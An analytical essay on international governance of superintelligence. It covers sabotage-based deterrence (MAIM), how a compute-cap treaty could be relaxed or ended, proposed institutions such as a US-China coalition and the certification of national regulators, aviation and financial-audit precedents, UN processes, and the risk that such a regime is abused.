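### Deterrence by sabotage

If sanctions failed, the draft would let members use force. A member with credible evidence that any country was trying to build superintelligence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. It would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind a target outside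 the agreement.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that threats of sabotage could restrain great powers even without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their view, no superpower would allow a rival to turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. Spies could tamper with a training run, hackers could damage the data centre, and missiles could destroy it as a last resort. Since each side would expect the other to sabotage a bid for dominance, neither would attempt one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also doubt that a moratorium would last without verification, because armed forces want some of the abilities it would ban.

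Sabotage makes cheating less attractive by reducing the expected gain. If rivals had a 90 per cent chance of wrecking a project worth $10 trillion, its expected value would fall to $1 trillion, still far more than the expected cost of $72 billion in the table. The chance of successful sabotage would have to exceed 99 per cent for the expected cost to exceed the expected gain, unless the threat of war added much more to the cost.

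Critics doubt that governments could be so sure of success. One of three RAND researchers who had criticised the idea earlier wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could strike the necessary targets without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if laboratories became very good at resisting hackers and spies, missiles would be the only threat left. Better security would then make this form of deterrence more dangerous, even though it helps to keep dangerous models from being stolen.

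Rivals would also need to know when to attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than MAIM's proponents admit. A government could overlook a real attempt or attack a harmless project.

Suppose a state watches 200 of its rival's large training runs over ten years, and only one is a real attempt at dominance. Its intelligence agencies have a 90 per cent chance of recognising that attempt, but they also mistake 5 per cent of the other runs for attempts at dominance. On average, they would raise about ten false alarms and 0.9 true ones. About 11 out of 12 alarms would be wrong, and each could lead to an attack on a nuclear power.

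The target could also make mistakes. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, and a government that expects sabotage may blame a rival. It could also mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney warn that confrontations over AI could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the danger of misread attacks, and suggest that governments build data centres away from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate.

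Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, so it is better to make such threats more stable. Wildeford and Delaney doubted that either country could gain a decisive advantage when their AI capabilities are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could grow quickly once AI systems did AI research without human help.

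Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that states would attack. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to start a war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. They add that this could change if a rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Scepticism about superintelligence also makes leaders less likely to accept burdensome limits on AI.

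Both MAIM and the coalition plan depend on detecting dangerous work and stopping it in time. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, called in 2023 for an international moratorium whose signatories would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that stable deterrence would require each side to see enough of the other's work, and mentions the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. MAIM would therefore need some of the same inspections as a treaty, and an attack could end them, as happened at Iran's bombed nuclear sites.

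*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests discouraging conflict by making the United States more resilient. In the Cold War, weapons that could survive a first strike gave the other side less reason to launch one. Similarly, if a country could withstand a rival's AI breakthrough and recover, the rival would gain less by being first. Resilience would also reduce the temptation to cheat on a treaty, and nobody could mistake it for an attack. It would not help if superintelligence escaped everyone's control.

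### How an agreement could be relaxed or ended

States are more likely to accept limits if they know how the limits could end. Finke surveyed eight sets of agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris climate agreement and the ozone treaties. None gives members a way to tell when its purpose has been fulfilled. They mostly set rules for leaving early.

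Several arms control treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea used such a clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States used one in 2002 to leave the treaty limiting missile defences. The Washington Naval Treaty had a minimum term of about 14 years, and any member could end it for everyone, at the end of that term or later, by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in 1934, and a naval arms race followed.

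Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training compute, while a few weaker countries remain outside. He distinguishes between ending the agreement and relaxing it by raising the cap in steps. He lists four qualities of a good condition for relaxation, from most to least important: it tracks the real danger, leaves states enough freedom that they stay in the agreement, is easy to verify and has worked before.

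No single condition does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify but is unrelated to whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without serious AI incidents could be misleading, because the weaker models that are permitted might behave well while stronger ones would not. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also deliberately cause an incident. A council of experts could assess the danger more accurately, but a government might refuse to let outsiders decide when it may resume development. Scher and colleagues would want researchers to have a multi-year record of solving problems in controlling AI.

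Finke recommends that members apply the cap for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. Members would then have to agree on its proposals, which must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He took the idea from the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed countries to study damage to the ozone layer before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. But Finke would impose limits from the start because AI develops much faster.

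This would let negotiators sign before agreeing on when advanced AI would be safe, but a state that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. Negotiators could prevent this by keeping the cap in force until members agreed to change it, though some states might then refuse to sign. A fixed cap would also weaken over the five years, because a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed to train a given model would compound to 243-fold.

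Finke would also let a member leave with four months' notice. He imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt site takes about 12 months, but one company completed a large AI facility in about four. With four months' notice, members could leave and resume development before that country was ready. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

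Finke wants members to be able to leave in time to compete, while Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice in their draft to make sure that a departing state cannot compete at all. A four-month notice period might persuade a nervous government to sign, but it would give the other members little time to respond if that government left to start a race. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause altogether if no outside country had a realistic chance of building advanced AI, so a coalition would have less reason to let its members leave as its control over chips improved.

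## Who would run such a regime

Someone has to set the limits, send inspectors and decide how to respond to violations. Two governments could do this themselves, or nearly 200 could share the work through an international organisation. The choice affects how fast the regime can act, who learns confidential information about data centres, and which countries must obey rules they did not write.

### Six designs

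The smallest arrangement has two members and no staff of its own. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other. American inspectors spent 13 years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each government could trust the findings because they came from its own people. The US-China channel for AI incidents is also bilateral, but it carries messages and gives neither side a right to inspect.

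| Design | Members | Powers | Speed | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral arrangement | The United States and China | Whatever each grants the other | Fast, unless the two quarrel | Each sees some of the other's |
| Coalition led by both | Two decide, many join | Training limits, inspections, sanctions | Same-day changes in an emergency | Very wide, and both leaders see everything |
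| Global inspectorate | Nearly all states | Inspections, then referral to the UN Security Council | Slow, because a veto can block action | Wide, held by international staff |
| Certification of regulators | Any state that qualifies | Grades governments, and members restrict trade with those that fail | Slow audits, faster national regulators | Narrow, because regulators keep most secrets at home |
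| Network of national institutes | Ten, without China | None over companies | Months for each joint exercise | Whatever developers agree to share |
| Scientific panel | 40 experts | None | About one main report a year | Mostly published research |

The network of institutes and the panel already exist, and both could support a stronger body. The institutes could design tests, and the panel could assess the evidence. A global inspectorate would most resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) doubt that this design would suit AI, because the agency refers violations to the Security Council, where politics can delay a response for longer than AI developers would take to release a new model. They propose certification instead. Researchers have worked out certification and the US-China coalition in more detail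 than the other designs.

### A coalition led by Washington and Beijing

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council would start with the United States and China as its only members, though they could admit others. It would set policy, approve and pay for the budget, and authorise challenge inspections, all by consensus. The technical body would do the daily work, from tracking chips to testing models. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could dismiss the director-general early. Either Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

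The director-general could make urgent changes without waiting for the Council. For example, if researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the director-general could lower the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP that day. The new limit would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

Before starting a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a company in any member country would have to submit its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the company could use only techniques on an approved list. An American or Chinese inspector could therefore block a French company's otherwise permitted training run by refusing to sign.

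The inspection rules are weakest between the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection. To compensate, Scher and colleagues would have the two countries each run a separate verification effort with their own intelligence agencies, and the technical body would share everything it learned with both. If the Council approved an inspection, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

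Other members would have little formal influence. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but an amendment would take effect as soon as the Council agreed on it. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects who leads in AI and that the rules can change faster when fewer governments have to agree. They allow that other powerful states could negotiate seats. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

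Governments would not have to adopt all this at once. Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they present as one hypothetical path:

1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. They begin to track chips and fund research on verification.
2. They open secure channels, tell each other about large training runs in advance, and exchange confidential yearly lists of their most important AI systems and data centres.
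3. They negotiate binding limits and try out ways of checking how chips are used, while other countries start to join.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to control superintelligence, and governments prepare for its social effects.
6. The world introduces superintelligence safely.

The US-China channel is part of the second stage. The earlier stages are useful even if the later ones never happen, since advance notice of training runs would make surprises less likely even without limits on them.

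Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft does not exist and that its numbers are guesses. They also acknowledge that it would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and risk leaking secrets. Secret projects, countries outside the coalition, or a new way of building AI that needs far less hardware could defeat it. They considered decommissioning AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI, and accepted that a country could break the rules much sooner.

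### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager and colleagues, a mostly academic group that included two Microsoft employees, propose that national regulators supervise companies. A new International AI Organization would write minimum standards with the regulators, then audit each country to see whether it had put the standards into law and could enforce them.

A certified country would have to license large data centres, models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the companies that train those models. Trager and colleagues suggest thresholds of 10^24 FLOP for models and 1,000 advanced chips for data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the same FLOP figure, but for a ban rather than a licence. Data centre operators would have to report which customers were training advanced models and refuse to serve any of them that lacked a licence. A large research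 model would need a licence even if the company never planned to release it, so the rules could have covered the kind of model behind most of the July attack.

Trade restrictions would give countries a reason to seek certification. Certified countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips to that country. A carmaker that designed its cars with a model trained in an uncertified country could lose its customers in every certified country.

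Sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues would therefore require countries to write the trade restrictions into their own law before being certified. The restrictions would then apply automatically, and a government would have to change its law to avoid them. But if one large market left, others might follow. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found international treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims.

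Under this design, most secrets would stay in their own country, because American officials would examine American models and Chinese officials Chinese ones, and the international auditors would see only how well each regulator worked. The standards could still reveal some secrets. If an American company discovered a training method that was ten times more efficient, the organisation should lower its compute threshold, but explaining why would tell competitors that the method existed. A government could brief only the organisation's head and a few trusted staff, or recommend the lower threshold without giving a reason. Other governments would have less reason to accept an unexplained recommendation.

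Countries too small to build a regulator could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, but would have to impose any penalties themselves. The leading AI countries would have reserved seats on the governing board, as the most advanced nuclear countries do at the International Atomic Energy Agency. Technical experts, civil society groups and countries without advanced AI would also be represented. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the organisation should belong to the UN, because the great powers' interests in AI differ more than they did in aviation or nuclear power.

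The scheme has three large gaps. It covers only civilian AI, so it would not restrain a military or intelligence project. Import controls are hard to apply to software, since nobody can tell from a finished car which AI model helped design it. And trade penalties, like the coalition's sanctions, would have the least effect on the United States and China.

### How aviation audits and financial lists get results

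The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 members, shows how an auditor without police powers can change what governments do. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it audits governments' laws, resources and ability to supervise aviation, not airlines or airports. Anyone can look up and compare countries' scores. If a government is not supervising safety adequately, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern". ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that this does not necessarily mean any particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

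Governments took time to accept this publicity. At the end of 2006, 87 of 189 members had agreed to let ICAO publish extracts from their audits (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). By mid-2008, all members had agreed to the publication of either a one-page chart or the full report (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). ICAO still keeps its security audits confidential, because published weaknesses could help attackers. AI auditors could likewise publish a country's overall score but withhold details of how its laboratories protect model weights.

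The pressure to meet ICAO standards comes from other governments. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if the country does not meet them, and China recognises foreign pilots' licences only if they meet them. Thailand came under this pressure in 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious problems with how it licensed airlines. International inspectors had no power to ground Thai aircraft, but Japan and South Korea blocked new Thai flights, ICAO published its warning in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating in December. The Thai government set up a new aviation regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in October 2017.

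Trager and colleagues note that the yearly number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. ICAO's audits can explain only a small part of the fall, since they began in 1999 and aircraft had also become much safer. ICAO carried out 97 audit activities from 2022 to 2024, including workshops, and postponed ten at governments' request. At that rate, it would need about six years to reach every member once, and an AI auditor would have to update its findings much more often.

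The second precedent, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), relies on banks to supply the pressure. The G7 countries founded it in 1989, and it publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing. Reviewers from other countries check whether a government has passed the necessary laws, then grade how well those laws achieve 11 intended outcomes. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and the most dangerous cases on a "black list".

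The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) cannot fine anyone, but foreign banks check payments from listed countries more closely or refuse them. Two economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cut the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. The FATF put Pakistan on the grey list in 2018 and removed it in 2022, after the country completed 34 required actions. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012. But the FATF's own review that year found that governments had done much better at passing laws than at making them work.

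Powerful countries have less to fear from the lists. In 2016 the FATF rated the United States "non-compliant" on its rules for identifying who owns a company, but the country did not meet the overall criteria for listing. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not put Russia on either list. An AI version of the lists would probably work well on middle-sized countries that want chips and customers. That could stop a company from moving to wherever the rules are weakest, but it would do little to restrain the United States or China.

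### What governments have said they will accept

Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted in the General Assembly against appointing the UN's scientific panel. It has been more willing to deal with China directly, as the incident channel shows. A bilateral arrangement is therefore the most plausible starting point for Washington, and an independent inspectorate is the least plausible.

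China has called for more international institutions. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported discussing a UN body for AI and asked for equal rights for all countries and respect for national sovereignty. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Neither proposal provides for foreign inspection of Chinese data centres. China also objects to "exclusive groupings" in technology, a position that would be awkward to defend if it held one of two seats on an Executive Council.

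The European Union already uses access to its market to impose rules on foreign companies. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine the provider. The EU also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2024, which requires members to manage the risks that AI poses to human rights and democracy but does not provide for inspectors. Neither the Act nor the convention covers national security. The EU's control over market access would suit a certification system, but EU countries' acceptance of inspectors from the Commission does not mean that they would accept Chinese inspectors.

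Smaller states have different priorities. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the meeting, said in *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (allAfrica) that the leading developers are concentrated in two countries and that developing countries worry they may never catch up. A regime that offered developing countries computing power, training and a vote would therefore be easier for them to join than one that offered only protection. The coalition draft provides access to supervised computing, but no vote.

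### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting in March 2026. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Secretary-General António Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, subject to the General Assembly's approval. They have no right to examine a company's models or visit a data centre. The panel also has little money. Member states told Guterres to support it from existing resources when the UN was running out of cash, though he told a journalist that he had no doubt about finding the funds.

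In its preliminary report of 1 July, the panel said that governments need evidence to make good rules, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. A shared assessment could help governments agree on which dangers to test for. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a group of 134 developing countries, warns in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies must balance scientific independence with political support or lose authority.

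The Global Dialogue, where governments discuss the panel's findings, has a more political task. Its second meeting will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. Governments will use the result in a September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. The first co-chairs reported that countries still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, so a two-day meeting is unlikely to create a new inspectorate. Agreeing on what counts as a serious incident would be a more realistic aim.

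### What a consensus rule does

Talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 showed how hard it is to get binding rules when every country has a veto. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Governments have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible text by leaving open whether it would be binding. The conference left that question open again, giving the experts two more years to develop a text and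 recommend its legal force. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that disputes over procedure also prevented members from reviewing how well they were carrying out the existing convention.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty was still possible. Requiring consensus keeps the countries that build these weapons in the talks. A month earlier, in a General Assembly committee that needs only a majority, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, but the vote was not binding.

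Unanimity is harder to reach as membership grows. If each member independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, two members would both accept it 98 per cent of the time, but 128 members would all accept it only 28 per cent of the time. Governments bargain with one another, so the true odds differ, but a small council still has a clear advantage.

Countries can also go ahead without the objectors. After the same convention produced only weak rules on landmines, Canada led separate talks, and 122 states signed a complete ban in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Mine use still fell sharply for many years, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave because they feared a Russian attack. An AI treaty without the United States and China would start out weaker than the mine ban, because it would not cover most of the companies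 that build the leading models.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a better compromise. Countries choose whether to join, but a two-thirds vote of the members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided that majorities of both developed and developing countries agree. The new limits then bind every member. An AI treaty could use a similar vote to lower its compute thresholds, with separate majorities for countries that have leading AI companies and those that do not. The United States and China would have to accept that they could lose a vote, which neither has offered to do.

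### When the regime is the danger

A body with enough power to stop dangerous AI could also use that power to do harm. Under the coalition draft, governments would track where AI researchers work, and American and Chinese officials could interview them and place auditors inside some organisations. Governments could turn this monitoring against their critics. The United States and China, as the coalition's leaders, could also learn much about other members' industries from the technical body's inspection results and chip registers.

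Inspectors have spied before. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. This helped discredit the inspection commission, which the UN replaced later that year. Trager and colleagues add that some states probably used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn nuclear secrets.

A powerful member can also capture an institution by controlling its leaders. The United States led a campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and members voted him out in April 2002. An international tribunal later ruled that his dismissal was unlawful. The coalition draft's director-general would be even easier to remove, because two governments could do it in private. Companies might also capture a regulator, since they know the most about the systems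 it has to judge and employ many of the people it would want to hire.

The draft would also concentrate power over AI itself. The technical body could allow training runs above the limit for purposes it considered safe, such as medicine, unless a Council member vetoed them. The United States and China could therefore approve exceptions for each other that no other country could block, while everyone else stayed below the limit.

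Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their plan, but they think the present course is more dangerous. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This argument is strong for anyone who expects such a system soon, but much weaker for anyone who doubts that it is near, because the surveillance would begin at once while the danger it prevents might never arrive. The argument also leaves out narrower regimes, such as one with a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which would give inspectors much less reason to monitor individual scientists.

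Both designs include safeguards. In the coalition draft, the technical body's staff could see training data only under supervision, what they opened would be recorded, and inspectors could not take storage devices out of the building. A researcher's government could have someone present when the researcher was interviewed. Trager and colleagues would put countries without advanced AI on the board and limit how long staff could serve. They also point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber and gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic groups, so that companies cannot outvote everyone else.

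These measures protect companies' secrets better than they protect people or small states. If a country thought the United States or China had abused the coalition's rules, it would have to complain to a Council on which the accused had a veto. A scientist wrongly suspected of forbidden research would depend on domestic courts, which are not independent in every country.

An outside body to hear appeals against sanctions would help. In 2009 the UN Security Council created an ombudsperson to hear from people on its list of al-Qaeda suspects, after European judges objected that those people had no fair way to challenge their listing. Since 2011, any name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep it or a member refers the case to the full Council. An AI treaty could copy this rule for sanctions on companies and researchers.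 It could also make the most intrusive powers expire every few years unless members renewed them.

Certification gives an international body much less power to abuse, but it does not protect people from their own government. Several states used the Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) recommendation on charities as a pretext to restrict groups that criticised them, and the FATF rewrote the recommendation in 2023 to discourage this. AI auditors would need to check whether a regulator had enough powers and whether it had overstepped them.
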